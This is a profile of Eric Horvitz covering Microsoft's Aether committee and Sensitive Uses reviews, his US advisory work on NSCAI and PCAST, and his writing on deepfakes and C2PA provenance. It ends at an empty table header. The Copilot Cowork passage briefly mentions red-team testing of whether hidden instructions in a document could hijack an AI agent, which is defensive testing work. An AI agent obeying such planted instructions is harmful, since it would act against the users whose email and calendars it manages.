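# Eric Horvitz: Microsoft's chief scientific officer, his government service and his views on AI risk

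## Who is Eric Horvitz, and what has he built inside Microsoft?

Eric Horvitz is a computer scientist who became Microsoft's first chief scientific officer in March 2020. He earned his MD and PhD at Stanford University and joined Microsoft in 1993 as a principal researcher. He co-founded and chaired Aether, the internal committee that advises the company's leadership on the ethics and safety of AI. Outside Microsoft, he has served on two US advisory bodies, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

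Horvitz studies how a machine or a person should decide when the facts are uncertain and there is no time to work everything out. The textbook answer in decision theory is to multiply, for each action, the probability of every possible outcome by its utility (a number for how good or bad it would be), add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total. On a hard problem, that calculation can take longer than the situation allows. A program that needs an hour to find the ideal treatment for a failing patient may do more harm than one that finds a decent treatment in a minute. In research on "bounded rationality," a system should therefore keep computing only while the expected gain from a better decision exceeds the expected loss from delay. Microsoft's biography of Horvitz lists models of bounded rationality among his main lines of work, along with ways for people and AI systems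 to work together. The company says his collaborations have produced working systems in healthcare, transportation, online commerce, operating systems and aerospace.

Before 2020 Horvitz directed Microsoft Research, which had labs in Redmond, New York, Montreal, Bangalore, Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Cambridge, England. Microsoft then created the post of chief scientific officer for him. GeekWire quoted him describing the job as "cross-company leadership on advances and trends related to scientific matters", and on questions where science, technology and society meet. He hoped to influence the company's investments and its sense of what surprises might lie ahead. Going by the stated duties, the job is largely advisory. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Healthcare, took over the labs and kept his healthcare duties.

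Horvitz is likely still Microsoft's chief scientific officer, but none of the sources here is a company statement made after Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Science, announced his departure. Stiffler (2026), in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*, reported on October 1 that Lee was leaving. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*, did not include Horvitz among the year's senior departures, though the list was not meant to be complete. Udinmwen (2026), in *Researchers warn advanced AI agents are quietly creating a knowledge gap*, called him chief scientific officer in June, and Microsoft's undated biography also gives him that title.

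### Aether's founding and members

Aether stands for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". The fullest public account of it is the *Aether Committee* page on Horvitz's website, where he writes that he and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, founded the committee in 2016. He also calls 2017 its first year, and many other accounts give that date. Both dates could be right if the founders agreed on the committee in 2016 and it started work in 2017, but Horvitz does not say this explicitly. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced the committee in March 2018, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft gives up “significant sales” over AI ethics concerns*. Microsoft's biography of Horvitz names only him as the founder.

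Aether's members came from across the company. Horvitz gives their fields (AI, ethics, law and policy) but not their names, though he mentions that Natasha Crampton, now Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, was once Aether's chief counsel. Working groups under the main committee, each with expert co-chairs and its own subject, investigated unsettled questions, built tools, and wrote guidance for engineers.

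Aether also helped to write Microsoft's AI principles. The company produced a first draft in 2016 and formally adopted the principles in 2018, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*. The six principles, which still head Microsoft's public page *Principles and approach*, are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. They are too broad to settle whether a sales team should sign a particular contract, so that question went to the working group on sensitive uses.

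### The Sensitive Uses review

In 2017 the Sensitive Uses working group proposed a test for picking out the AI products and deals that needed a closer look before they went ahead. Under the definition on Horvitz's page, a case is sensitive if the use or misuse of the system has a significant probability of doing any of the following:

- causing a person significant physical or psychological injury;
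- harming a person's legal position or life opportunities, which covers immigration status, rights in the criminal justice system, and access to credit, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance and welfare;
- restricting or undermining a person's human rights, including privacy, freedom of movement, freedom of expression, peaceful assembly and freedom from discrimination.

One of these is enough. Meeting the test does not block a project; it sends the project to review.

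While Aether ran the process, a difficult case could go through several levels. It began with the team behind the product or deal. The Sensitive Uses working group, whose reviewers came from several fields, examined how the system might fail, how people might use it and whom it might affect. The group compared the case with earlier ones, which served as precedent, and drew up guidance for the team and the company. If the case was new or hard, the group presented it to the main Aether Committee, which discussed and refined the advice. Aether took unresolved questions to Microsoft's senior leadership team with a summary of the case and, often, several options and their tradeoffs.

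At the highest level of this process, Aether's role was to make recommendations. Its authority at lower levels is less clear. Horvitz writes of "potential gating" by the Sensitive Uses reviewers, which implies that they could hold a product back, but he does not explain who could overrule them.

Face recognition shows how the criteria apply to a sale. *Microsoft is turning down some sales over AI ethics* (Boyle, 2018) reports that Horvitz, in a talk at Carnegie Mellon University in April 2018, quoted a restriction that Microsoft had written into some of its deals, under which the customer "may not use data-driven pattern recognition for use in face recognition". Horvitz named no customer and did not explain the reasoning, but it is easy to reconstruct. If a police camera matches the wrong face, officers may arrest an innocent person, which harms that person's legal position. Even if the camera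 matches every face correctly, the police could use it to record who attended a protest, which would affect privacy and the right to assemble. The restriction lets Microsoft make the sale while prohibiting the dangerous use, but it protects people only as far as the customer obeys it.

### The Office of Responsible AI

In 2019 Aether helped set up the Office of Responsible AI, which Crampton leads, and handed over much of its work. The office took charge of the Sensitive Uses review and of Microsoft's dealings with outsiders on AI policy. The office and Aether's experts wrote the Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook that turns the six principles into requirements for product teams. Aether continued to advise leadership, the new office and the engineering teams on questions that the rulebook did not yet cover.

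So the office now has the power to make teams comply. Teams must notify it of any sensitive use, according to Microsoft's entry for the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary disclosure scheme run by the OECD. The office also keeps a list of "restricted uses" and places specific limits on them.

The number of cases has grown. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (September 2026) lists more than 1,900 Sensitive Uses submissions since 2019. More than 450 of them, close to a quarter, arrived between July 2025 and June 2026. Nearly 30% of that year's cases were custom systems for particular customers. Of these systems, about a fifth were for healthcare and life sciences and a tenth for financial services.

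Horvitz calls the definition of a sensitive use "remarkably stable", and its three headings remain, though the wording is slightly looser. Microsoft now refers to "foreseeable use or misuse" instead of the "significant probability" of harm on Horvitz's page, and to any consequential impact on life opportunities instead of only a negative one. Read literally, the newer version covers more cases, though it may only be a shorter summary of the same rule.

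Microsoft has published an outline of one recent review, of Copilot Health, from start to finish. Copilot Health is a section of the Copilot chatbot where people can combine their health questions, medical records and data from wearable devices. Microsoft says it did the review because health information is sensitive. Of the three criteria, Copilot Health most clearly meets the one on injury, because someone who gets a bad answer about a symptom may put off seeing a doctor.

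The product team and the Office of Responsible AI concentrated on two risks. The first was that answers would not rest on credible medical sources, so the team adopted a National Academy of Medicine framework for judging sources and added answer cards written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. The second was that users would leave out something important, so the team designed the chatbot to ask follow-up questions. Microsoft gives the example of a person who asks about calf pain without mentioning a recent long-haul flight, which should make a doctor think of a blood clot. Members of the public and more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries helped test the chatbot. In May 2026, Microsoft opened the service to selected US adults.

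The review ended with Microsoft modifying the product and limiting its release. It is hard to tell how much of this the reviewers required, because Microsoft does not separate their requirements from precautions the health team would have taken anyway.

Microsoft's review of Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends email and manages calendars for users, suggests that the program is drifting from its original question. Microsoft reviewed Cowork because of its "agentic capabilities" (its ability to carry out tasks by itself), a phrase that does not appear in the three criteria. The reviewers and Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, looked mainly at security and accuracy, including whether hidden instructions in a document could hijack the agent. Cowork must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission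 at the start. It also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance, a safeguard that does relate to the older concern about life opportunities. More than 30% of the program's cases in the year to June 2026 involved agents or similar forms of autonomy.

### LASER studies

Aether gave up some of its work in 2019 but still organizes LASER ("Longer-term AI Safety in Engineering and Research") studies. For each study, it assembles experts from different teams, who spend weeks or months examining what a potentially disruptive new technology can do and what could go wrong. They report the results to senior leadership and recommend immediate safeguards and longer research projects. Unlike a Sensitive Uses review, which deals with a particular product or customer, a LASER study can examine a new capability before anyone has decided what to build with it.

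Horvitz singles out two of these studies as influential. They examined pre-release versions of GitHub Copilot, which writes computer code, and GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023. He writes that the experts gave guidance to the product teams months before either system became generally available. Others at Microsoft were also studying GPT-4 then, and Herrera notes that Lee helped assess it before its release.

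GPT-4 did not fit the older process well. The Sensitive Uses criteria work best when reviewers know what a system is for and who will use it, but people can use a general language model for almost anything. A broad study of the model's abilities was a sensible response. Horvitz writes that the LASER teams identified "potentially costly behaviors" and recommended mitigations and further research. He does not list the behaviors or say which recommendations the product teams adopted, so outsiders cannot verify that the work was "influential."

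According to Horvitz, Aether still leads the studies. His page is undated, but a LASER report on media authentication appeared in 2026, so the program has outlasted the 2019 reorganization. The Office of Responsible AI now runs a similar program, Emerging Technologies, which examines capabilities such as AI memory and agents that operate a computer, and gives teams guidance before formal policy exists. Microsoft dates that program to 2025, although it had already credited a "Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team" with such guidance in 2024 in the previous year's report. Microsoft does not explain how the office and Aether divide this work.

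### How much power did Aether have?

The strongest claim for Aether's influence comes from the 2018 talk at Carnegie Mellon, where Horvitz said, "I'm happy to say that this committee has teeth," and added, "Significant sales have been cut off." Several outlets reported the remarks, including OnMSFT, which relied on GeekWire's report. CIO Dive wrote that Microsoft had ended sales to "potential customers", which sounds more like turning down new business than cancelling existing contracts. CIO Dive later added a clarification about Horvitz's comments and a statement from the company.

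All of these articles come from one speech by the committee's chair, who named no customers and gave no sums of money or number of cases. On his website he says much the same in calmer language, writing that the reviews have led Microsoft to decline some customer engagements and to limit others where the risks were high. The contract wording he quoted in 2018 is specific enough to make this plausible, but he is describing his own committee, and the figures on Microsoft's reviews also come from Microsoft.

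Those figures do not settle the question either, because Microsoft reports the number of submissions but not how many ended in refusal or conditions, or how often executives set the reviewers' advice aside. If executives accepted nearly everything Aether recommended, they could have been deferring to it, or Aether could equally have learned to recommend only what they would accept. Telling the two apart would require records of individual cases or testimony from people who lost an argument, and neither Horvitz nor Microsoft has supplied these in the accounts used here.

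Events elsewhere in the company are a reason for caution. In March 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its entire ethics and society team, a group separate from Aether that helped product teams put the AI principles into practice. The cut was part of a round of 10,000 layoffs, and the Office of Responsible AI remained in place. Nguyen (2024), in *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year*, reported that the company's total responsible AI staff then grew from 350 to more than 400 people in the second half of 2023. That figure is again Microsoft's own, and a headcount does not show whether the people who remained could stop a launch. The layoffs did not directly affect Aether, but they show that Microsoft was willing to disband an AI ethics team while it was bringing OpenAI's models into its products.

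Aether's formal place in the company has become harder to see since then. In its 2025 report, Microsoft still named the committee, alongside Microsoft Research and the AI Red Team, among the groups with "critical functions" in finding, measuring and managing AI risks. The 2026 report mentions neither Aether nor the LASER studies. In that report, Microsoft describes executive oversight by a Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly and is led by Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. Vice presidents from each part of the business sit on the council, and a committee of the board of directors follows the work.

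The omission does not prove that Aether has closed. Microsoft's biography of Horvitz still lists him as its chair, and a report about mandatory reviews could easily leave out a committee that only advises. But since 2019 the Office of Responsible AI has been responsible for the reviews that once gave Aether a direct say over products and sales, and it now also does some of the early study of new capabilities.

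## What did Horvitz do on the two US advisory bodies?

Horvitz helped write recommendations for two federal advisory bodies, neither of which had the power to carry them out. On the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), he chaired the group that worked out how defense and intelligence agencies should build and use AI responsibly. On the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), he co-led two studies, one on patient safety and the other on keeping power grids, water systems and similar infrastructure working when something goes wrong with the computers that run them.

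### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created NSCAI in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 to recommend ways to advance AI for the country's security and defense. The act listed many subjects for the commission to examine, including international competition, research funding, the workforce, data standards, the risks of military use, and ethics. Congressional committees and their leaders picked twelve of the fifteen commissioners, according to NSCAI, and the secretaries of defense and commerce picked the other three.

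Adam Smith, then the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, appointed Horvitz to the AI commission. C4ISRNET's *House leaders appoint new members to AI commission* (2018) reported the appointment on November 14, 2018, and said that the committee's Republican chairman had chosen Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Alphabet. Schmidt later chaired the commission.

The commissioners started work in spring 2019, sent Congress recommendations along the way, and delivered the final report on March 1, 2021. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* concluded that the government was "not organizing or investing to win" a technology competition and had to spend far more on AI. The best-known figure, $32 billion for fiscal year 2026, appears in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's summary, *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) Releases Final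 Report and Recommendations*. The Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* later adopted the figure as a target of at least $32 billion a year for AI outside defense. Congress had not yet reached that level, so the roadmap also asked for emergency funding to close the gap.

All fifteen commissioners approved the final report, so Horvitz shares responsibility for its conclusions, but his approval does not show that he wrote any particular chapter. His own contribution is clearest in the work on ethics.

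### The "Key Considerations"

Horvitz chaired the commission's "line of effort" on ethics and responsible AI, whose other members were the commissioners Jason Matheny, Mignon Clyburn and José-Marie Griffiths. The group's main product was a set of recommended practices. NSCAI published an early version in July 2020 and put an updated one in an appendix to its final report. The longer version is *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, by Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021), who wrote it for national security agencies but thought most of it applied to AI in general.

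By then the government had many principles for AI. The Defense Department, for example, had promised in February 2020 to "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". Engineers could not tell from a promise like that what to measure or when a system was good enough to use. Horvitz and his co-authors tried to fill this gap with practices for each stage of a system's life, which they described as a minimum.

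One of their central points is that some settings that look technical are value judgments. Their example is a medical program that estimates a patient's chance of being ill and recommends treatment above a cutoff. With a lower cutoff, the program misses fewer sick people but sends more healthy people for costly and possibly dangerous treatment. If missing an illness is nine times as bad as treating a healthy person, the best cutoff is 10%, because a one-in-ten chance of the larger harm then balances a nine-in-ten chance of the smaller one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best cutoff is 50%. More data can improve the estimate but cannot determine how bad each mistake is, so somebody has to decide. Horvitz and colleagues want agencies to make that decision deliberately, write it down and have experts review it.

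This is close to Horvitz's research on decisions under uncertainty, and the same reasoning applies to a system that flags a person as a security threat.

Three of the other recommendations are concrete enough that an outsider could check whether an agency had followed them:

- **Records and audit trails.** An agency should document where its training data came from, what the system is for, how it did in tests, and when it needs testing again. It should also log what the system and its users do in operation. If a soldier uses an AI-enabled weapon and the result breaks the laws of war, a military tribunal should be able to reconstruct what happened.
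- **Red teaming.** Dedicated teams should try to break a system and make it violate its rules. Few people have the skills for this, so the authors suggest that agencies or whole armed services share such teams.
- **A full-time official in charge.** Every agency critical to national security, and every branch of the armed services, should have a responsible AI lead who belongs to its senior leadership and does no other job.

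The paper also questions a common safeguard, the "human in the loop" who must approve what the machine proposes. People often get into the habit of confirming a computer's results without looking at them, and they may freeze if the machine suddenly hands over control. The paper recommends auditing the person and the machine as a pair, showing the operator how confident the system is, and planning handovers in advance. This analysis seems right, and it means human approval is a much weaker guarantee than it sounds.

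Some of the advice resembles what Horvitz had already set up at Microsoft through Aether. The group asked agencies to list outcomes that a system must never produce and to create a special review for the most sensitive or high-risk systems. It went further than Microsoft's published process by asking agencies to let people appeal a system's decisions that affect them. It also told agencies to support oversight by Congress, but noted that no external oversight mechanism existed specifically for AI in national security and left open how to add to the existing checks.

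### What reached law and policy

In the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners wrote that Congress had put "a number of" their recommendations into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, and that the executive branch had adopted some as well. The preface does not list these recommendations, so it does not show whether any came from Horvitz's group.

The closest match in the 2021 act is a section directing the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to create a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. The ethics group wanted common standards for testing AI. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the chapter of NSCAI's final report that draws most directly on the group's work, assigns the job of providing them to NIST. But this match does not prove that Congress got the idea from the commission. Horvitz and his co-authors cite the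 section as existing legal authority for the guidance they want and do not take credit for it.

The Defense Department also influenced NSCAI. It adopted its AI principles five months before the first version of the "Key Considerations" appeared, and HFES notes that the "Key Considerations" drew partly on the Defense Innovation Board's earlier recommendations to the department. The Pentagon also already had a dedicated lead for responsible AI, while NSCAI found that people at other national security agencies usually did this work part-time and as volunteers. In recommending full-time leads, NSCAI was therefore mostly asking the rest of the government to do what the Pentagon already did.

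### Conflicts of interest and closed meetings

The commission recommended that the government buy and fund much more AI, and several of its members came from companies that stood to gain. Horvitz worked for Microsoft and Andy Jassy for Amazon Web Services, and Schmidt was still a technical adviser to Alphabet's board when he joined. The commission responded to doubts about its independence by saying that its members were diverse and also included academics and national security professionals, that they reached consensus across party lines, and that they consulted widely with civil society. Those are reasonable points, but consensus is weak evidence of independence when several members have similar interests.

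This objection applies less to Horvitz's part of the work than to the spending recommendations. Audit trails and outside testing burden suppliers, and the "Key Considerations" acknowledge that both will make AI systems more expensive. Still, a company of Microsoft's size can absorb those costs more easily than a small competitor. The document also cites Microsoft's guidance several times as a model, among many sources from universities, government and other companies.

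The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, sued in 2019 for access to the commission's records and meetings. According to EPIC, the commission opened none of its plenary or working group meetings to the public in its first year.

The case involved two laws. The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to hand over existing records on request. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers without being asked. In December 2019, Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to dismiss the Electronic Privacy Information Center's (EPIC's) claims under the first law (*Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). In June 2020, he took up the harder question of whether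 one body could be subject to both laws and ruled that it could (*EPIC v. AI Commission*, 2020). As Lawfare explained, the commission then had to hold open meetings. The parties settled in July 2021, and EPIC (2021) said that it had won twice.

In its final report, the commission presented openness as one of its guiding principles, citing five public plenary sessions with about 15 hours of deliberation, more than 2,500 pages released in response to records requests, and over 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. But EPIC's account and the dates of the rulings suggest that the commission became this open largely because a court made it. The first version of the "Key Considerations" from Horvitz's group came out only a month after the second ruling, so the group probably did most of the drafting in private, though it says it consulted academics, civil society, companies and federal agencies.

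### Autonomous weapons

The commission's most disputed position was its refusal to support a global ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* argues that such weapons can comply with the laws of war if they are well designed and tested and a human commander authorizes their use. The commissioners believed that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure this and saw little evidence that rival countries had equally strict ones. They also doubted that a ban would work, because any promise from Russia or China would probably be "empty" (quoted in The Next Web, 2021).

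Opponents of the weapons dispute the first step of this argument. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasts the commission's confidence with the view of human rights and arms control groups that fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to obey the laws of war. Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* explains that such a weapon's behavior is hard to predict because the person who launches it does not choose a specific target. The commission examined how this unpredictability could affect relations between states, such as by setting off an unintended escalation, but in the article's view it did not look closely enough at the danger to civilians.

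The commission did propose other limits, including a public US declaration that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons. It wanted the United States to press Russia and China to declare the same, and to hold talks with both countries about how AI could affect crises. It also called for international standards for testing AI-enabled weapons, and for research on ways to verify future treaties and stop these weapons from spreading.

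The commission admits that nobody could verify the nuclear pledge either, yet thinks it would be worth having. The difference seems to be what a country would gain by cheating. A country has little reason to let a machine launch its nuclear weapons if it believes that its rivals will not do so. But ordinary autonomous weapons promise an advantage on the battlefield, so countries would be more tempted to break a ban in secret. That is some reason to reject a treaty that depends on trust, but it does not answer the concern about civilians, who would face the same risk whether or not other countries kept their word.

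Horvitz approved the report along with everyone else, and the commissioners suggested that his group's practices could help provide a basis for international standards for these weapons. The "Key Considerations" say that an operator should get enough information to distinguish fighters from civilians and from soldiers who have surrendered. This does not show that he wrote the judgment against a ban or argued for it inside the commission.

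### PCAST's patient safety study

PCAST brings together outside experts to advise the president on science and technology. It had 28 of these experts at the time of Horvitz's two studies. Horvitz served under President Biden. He was a member by September 2023 and was still one in January 2024. Microsoft now describes him as a former member but doesn't give dates.

He led the patient safety study with Joe Kiani, the head of the medical technology company Masimo and founder of the Patient Safety Movement Foundation, according to Kumar in *PCAST Report Urges Federal Leadership on Patient Safety*. The council sent its report, *A Transformational Effort on Patient Safety*, to Biden in September 2023. A 1999 report had estimated that preventable medical errors killed tens of thousands of Americans a year, and as recently as 2018 researchers still found harm from care in one in four hospital admissions,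 according to *Advancing Patient Safety*, a later article in *The Milbank Quarterly*.

The council's four recommendations covered leadership, prevention, fairness and research. It asked for a White House patient safety coordinator who would report to the president. It wanted the health department to encourage hospitals to adopt proven safety measures. It also wanted annual public reporting of "never events", which are errors that should never happen, such as operating on the wrong patient. Reporting would become quarterly within five years, according to Healthcare Innovation's *PCAST Report Recommends ‘National Enterprise’ to Accelerate Patient Safety* (2023). The council also urged hospitals to work with the patients and communities that unsafe care harms most. AI came up only in the research recommendation, which included best practices for AI as one part of a national agenda, according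 to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 steps to improve patient safety*.

Public reporting was the most ambitious of these ideas and probably the hardest to achieve. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Will Biden follow his experts’ advice for reducing medical errors?* pointed out that industry opposition had defeated similar efforts since the Clinton administration. The study also gave no cost estimate and left many details to federal agencies. Horvitz and Kiani said at a public meeting that safety investments would save money for hospitals and insurers. That may be true over time, but hospitals would still need to know how much they must spend first. Lisa Cooper, a member of their working group, said she had pushed unsuccessfully for a deeper look at equity. The central proposal, a coordinator answering to the president, also depended on the president's support, and Biden left office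 sixteen months after receiving it.

### PCAST's study of infrastructure

The other study was about "cyber-physical" systems, in which computers control physical equipment. An attacker who shuts down the software at a water plant, for example, may cut off people's water. A January 2024 briefing on PCAST's *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024) lists Horvitz and Phil Venables of Google as co-leads of a group that also included Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, and Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy. PCAST released the report the following month.

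The report emphasized resilience, the ability of a system to withstand a failure or attack and recover quickly, rather than only keeping attackers out. According to WaterISAC, a security information service for water utilities, its main recommendations were to set performance goals, coordinate research, strengthen the government's own capacity and get industry and company boards more involved. The White House's *PCAST Releases Report on Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024) gave a prominent role to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which already worked with the operators of cyber-physical systems.

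In this case, a recommendation clearly led to government action. The council had asked NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, to draw up a more unified research agenda. In August 2024 the government assigned an interagency committee to write a national research plan, and the committee's charge includes assessing the council's findings (NITRD, 2024). The government requested comments a month later. *Public Input on the National Cyber-Physical Systems Resilience Plan* (NITRD, 2024), which collects them, cites the council's report as the reason for the request. This is good evidence that officials took the study seriously, but it doesn't show that any power company or water utility became more resilient. The plan was also begun less than five months before a change of president, so its completion depended on the next administration.

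### Senate testimony and the NIH

Horvitz also advised Congress as a representative of Microsoft. On May 3, 2022, he testified at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace* (2022). His written statement, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (Horvitz, 2022), gives his Microsoft title and offers the company's help. According to The Washington Times (2022), he told the senators that the Defense Department did not deserve to be singled out as failing, since it was trying to catch up, and that many of its operations would benefit from even basic machine learning. The second point may well be correct, but it came from an executive of a company that sells machine learning tools.

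Microsoft says that Horvitz has served on advisory committees of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) but does not name them. *Creation of AI Working Group* (Tabak and Gregurick, 2024), a presentation to the NIH director's advisory committee, describes a working group on AI that the agency created in June 2024. The group was to recommend where new AI methods could help biomedical research, what data and computing power they would need, and how to handle privacy, security, ethics and cost. The presentation does not list the group's members, so it does not establish whether Horvitz was one of them.

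## What has Horvitz written about deepfakes, and can real media be authenticated?

A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video of people or events that someone has made or altered with AI. Horvitz has worked on the problem since 2019. He doubts that software can keep spotting fakes, so he wants the people who make authentic photographs and recordings to attach evidence of where they came from. A signed record can show who vouches for a file and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the scene was real. It is least secure when it comes from an ordinary camera.

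### Interactive and compositional deepfakes

Horvitz (2022), in *On the Horizon*, described two kinds of deepfake that he expected to go beyond the single fake clips of the time. An interactive deepfake impersonates a person live, for example on a video call, with a copied face and voice that respond to what others say. A compositional deepfake is a set of fakes, released over time and fitted around real events, that together support a false explanation of those events. Horvitz calls the result a "synthetic history".

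He thought a synthetic history could be more persuasive than any single fake, because people look for stories that tie events together and a false story can be designed to do this better than the truth. He described an early version that used no deepfakes. In November 2021, a Russian television series on YouTube falsely linked US-funded laboratories in Ukraine to biological weapons. When Russia invaded in February 2022, ten news sites under Russian control or influence simultaneously cited the claim as already known from the year before.

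Horvitz warns of a "post-epistemic world" in which people cannot tell fact from fiction. He later repeated the phrase on a Microsoft page about provenance tools. People in such a world would believe some fakes and could easily dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Researchers call the second effect the "liar's dividend" because it benefits anyone with something to deny.

The paper is a forecast and reports no experiments, so its predictions have to be checked against what has happened since. The technology for live impersonation now exists. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), a Microsoft report that Horvitz co-wrote, cites publicly available software that swaps faces during a video call. But the report still lists compositional deepfakes as a future trend.

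Two deceptions from early 2026 look more like the older kind. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* reports that the White House shared a doctored image of a protester, and that Russian influence operations were spreading AI-generated videos to discourage Ukrainians from enlisting. The Russian videos were part of a longer campaign, which is closer to what Horvitz described than a single altered image is, but nothing in the article suggests that they formed a synthetic history.

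His warning about the liar's dividend has held up better. Young and colleagues cite a January 2026 Atlantic article about Iran as an example of people using AI detector results to dismiss authentic content.

### Why Horvitz does not rely on detection

Horvitz concluded that neither people nor software would be able to recognize deepfakes reliably. His argument starts from the generative adversarial network, an early method for making deepfakes. Engineers train two programs against each other, one to make fakes and the other to distinguish them from real examples. Every improvement in the second program helps the first improve.

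The conclusion doesn't quite follow. A generator that fools the detector it was trained against may still leave traces that a different detector can find, and many newer image generators aren't trained this way. The argument is sounder in its more general form, which is that someone who can test fakes against a detector can keep changing them until they pass.

The figures in the 2026 report support a moderate version of his view. Microsoft's AI for Good team estimates that its private detectors could be about 95% accurate if the generator is already known and nobody is trying to fool them. Off-the-shelf image detectors scored below 70% for precision (the share of flagged images that really are fake) on difficult tests. Under deliberate attack, some detectors have caught fewer than 30% of deepfakes. But when Microsoft's researchers trained a detector on the altered images, the success rate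 of one kind of attack fell from 41% to 2%.

Even a detector with 95% accuracy can be wrong about most of the images it flags when fakes are rare. Suppose it is right 95% of the time about both real and fake images, and one image in a hundred is fake. Out of 10,000 images, it will flag 95 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real ones, so about five out of six flagged images will be real. The report also says that people trust a good detector more, so its mistakes do more damage. It recommends keeping detectors as a last resort, mainly for forensic experts and for fakes from openly available models that carry no marks.

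Horvitz's 2022 paper proposed a wide range of other defenses:

- more support for journalists and citizen reporters who witness events themselves;
- education about new forms of manipulation;
- stronger identity checks for important online meetings, including questions that an impersonator would struggle to answer;
- monitoring of governments and groups with a record of disinformation;
- laws with stiff penalties that still protect free speech, and restraint by laboratories in releasing their most powerful tools.

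The identity checks matter most against live impersonation, because a record attached to a finished file can't help someone already on a call. Horvitz therefore wanted media authentication that works in real time. For photographs and recordings, he put much of his hope in provenance, the record of a file's source and editing history.

### From Davos to C2PA

Horvitz traces this work to the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 2019. In Microsoft's *What can we do?* (2021), he writes that he reviewed several deepfake videos with the director of a major news organization, who asked him the question in the title. Horvitz sketched an answer and took it to Microsoft specialists in signal processing, security and cryptographic ledgers. He wanted a "glass-to-glass" system, running from the light reaching a camera's sensor to the pixels on a viewer's screen.

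This became an Aether project called AMP. *AMP* (England, Malvar, Horvitz and colleagues, 2020) described a working version. A publisher signs a record of each file, called a manifest, and registers it in a ledger that a group of media organizations would govern. A video's manifest covers every few seconds separately, so a player can check the video as it arrives. A watermark helps the player find the manifest if it becomes separated from the file. Horvitz later argued that public ledgers would also make it harder to backdate a fake, as someone creating a synthetic history may need to do.

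Microsoft then formed Project Origin with the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and The New York Times to develop the approach for news. The *Aether Committee* page dates the project to 2019, while Horvitz's 2021 post implies 2020. Adobe was leading a similar effort, the Content Authenticity Initiative, to let creators claim their work and show its history.

In February 2021, Microsoft and the BBC joined Adobe, Arm, Intel and Truepic to found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which drew on both projects to write one open standard. Project Origin's news work later moved to the International Press Telecommunications Council, which keeps a list of verified news publishers, according to Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media*.

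C2PA has grown quickly. About three years after its founding, it had nearly 100 member companies and more than 2,000 supporting organizations, according to *Together*, a post on Horvitz's website. By February 2026, Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* put the total at more than 6,000 members and affiliates. These figures are a poor measure of how many photographs carry a signature, because joining takes less effort than putting the standard into a product.

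### One photograph, from camera to viewer

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flood with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera computes a hash of the image, a short code that will no longer match if anyone alters the file. It puts the hash in a manifest with details such as the time and the camera model, then signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature, but producing it requires the key.

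At the newspaper, an editor crops and brightens the picture. The old hash no longer matches the image, so the editing software creates a new manifest that lists the changes and refers to the original, and the newspaper signs it. If the software did not support the standard, the chain would break here.

The newspaper then posts the picture on a social network. Some networks remove manifests during upload. Services that distribute media also often compress files to suit different screens and connections, which changes the hash again. A platform could sign another manifest for its compressed copy, as the designers of AMP intended.

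Finally, a reader opens the picture in a browser or on a checking website. The software looks for a manifest, confirms that the signer has a valid certificate on an approved list, and compares the hash in the manifest with the hash of the file.

If everything matches, the reader knows that the newspaper signed this exact file and that nobody has changed it since. The reader can also see what the newspaper said about the picture's history, but still has to trust that it is accurate. The signature does not prove that the flood happened where the caption places it, or that nobody staged the scene. A missing signature proves even less, because most authentic photographs do not have one. The Decoder reports that Horvitz told MIT Technology Review he often has to explain to lawmakers that the labels show where something came from, not whether it is true.

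### The 2026 Microsoft study

Young and colleagues spent several months of 2025 examining how well this system and its two main alternatives stand up to attack. Their work was one of Microsoft's LASER studies, and Horvitz's office commissioned it. They compared three methods:

| Method | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
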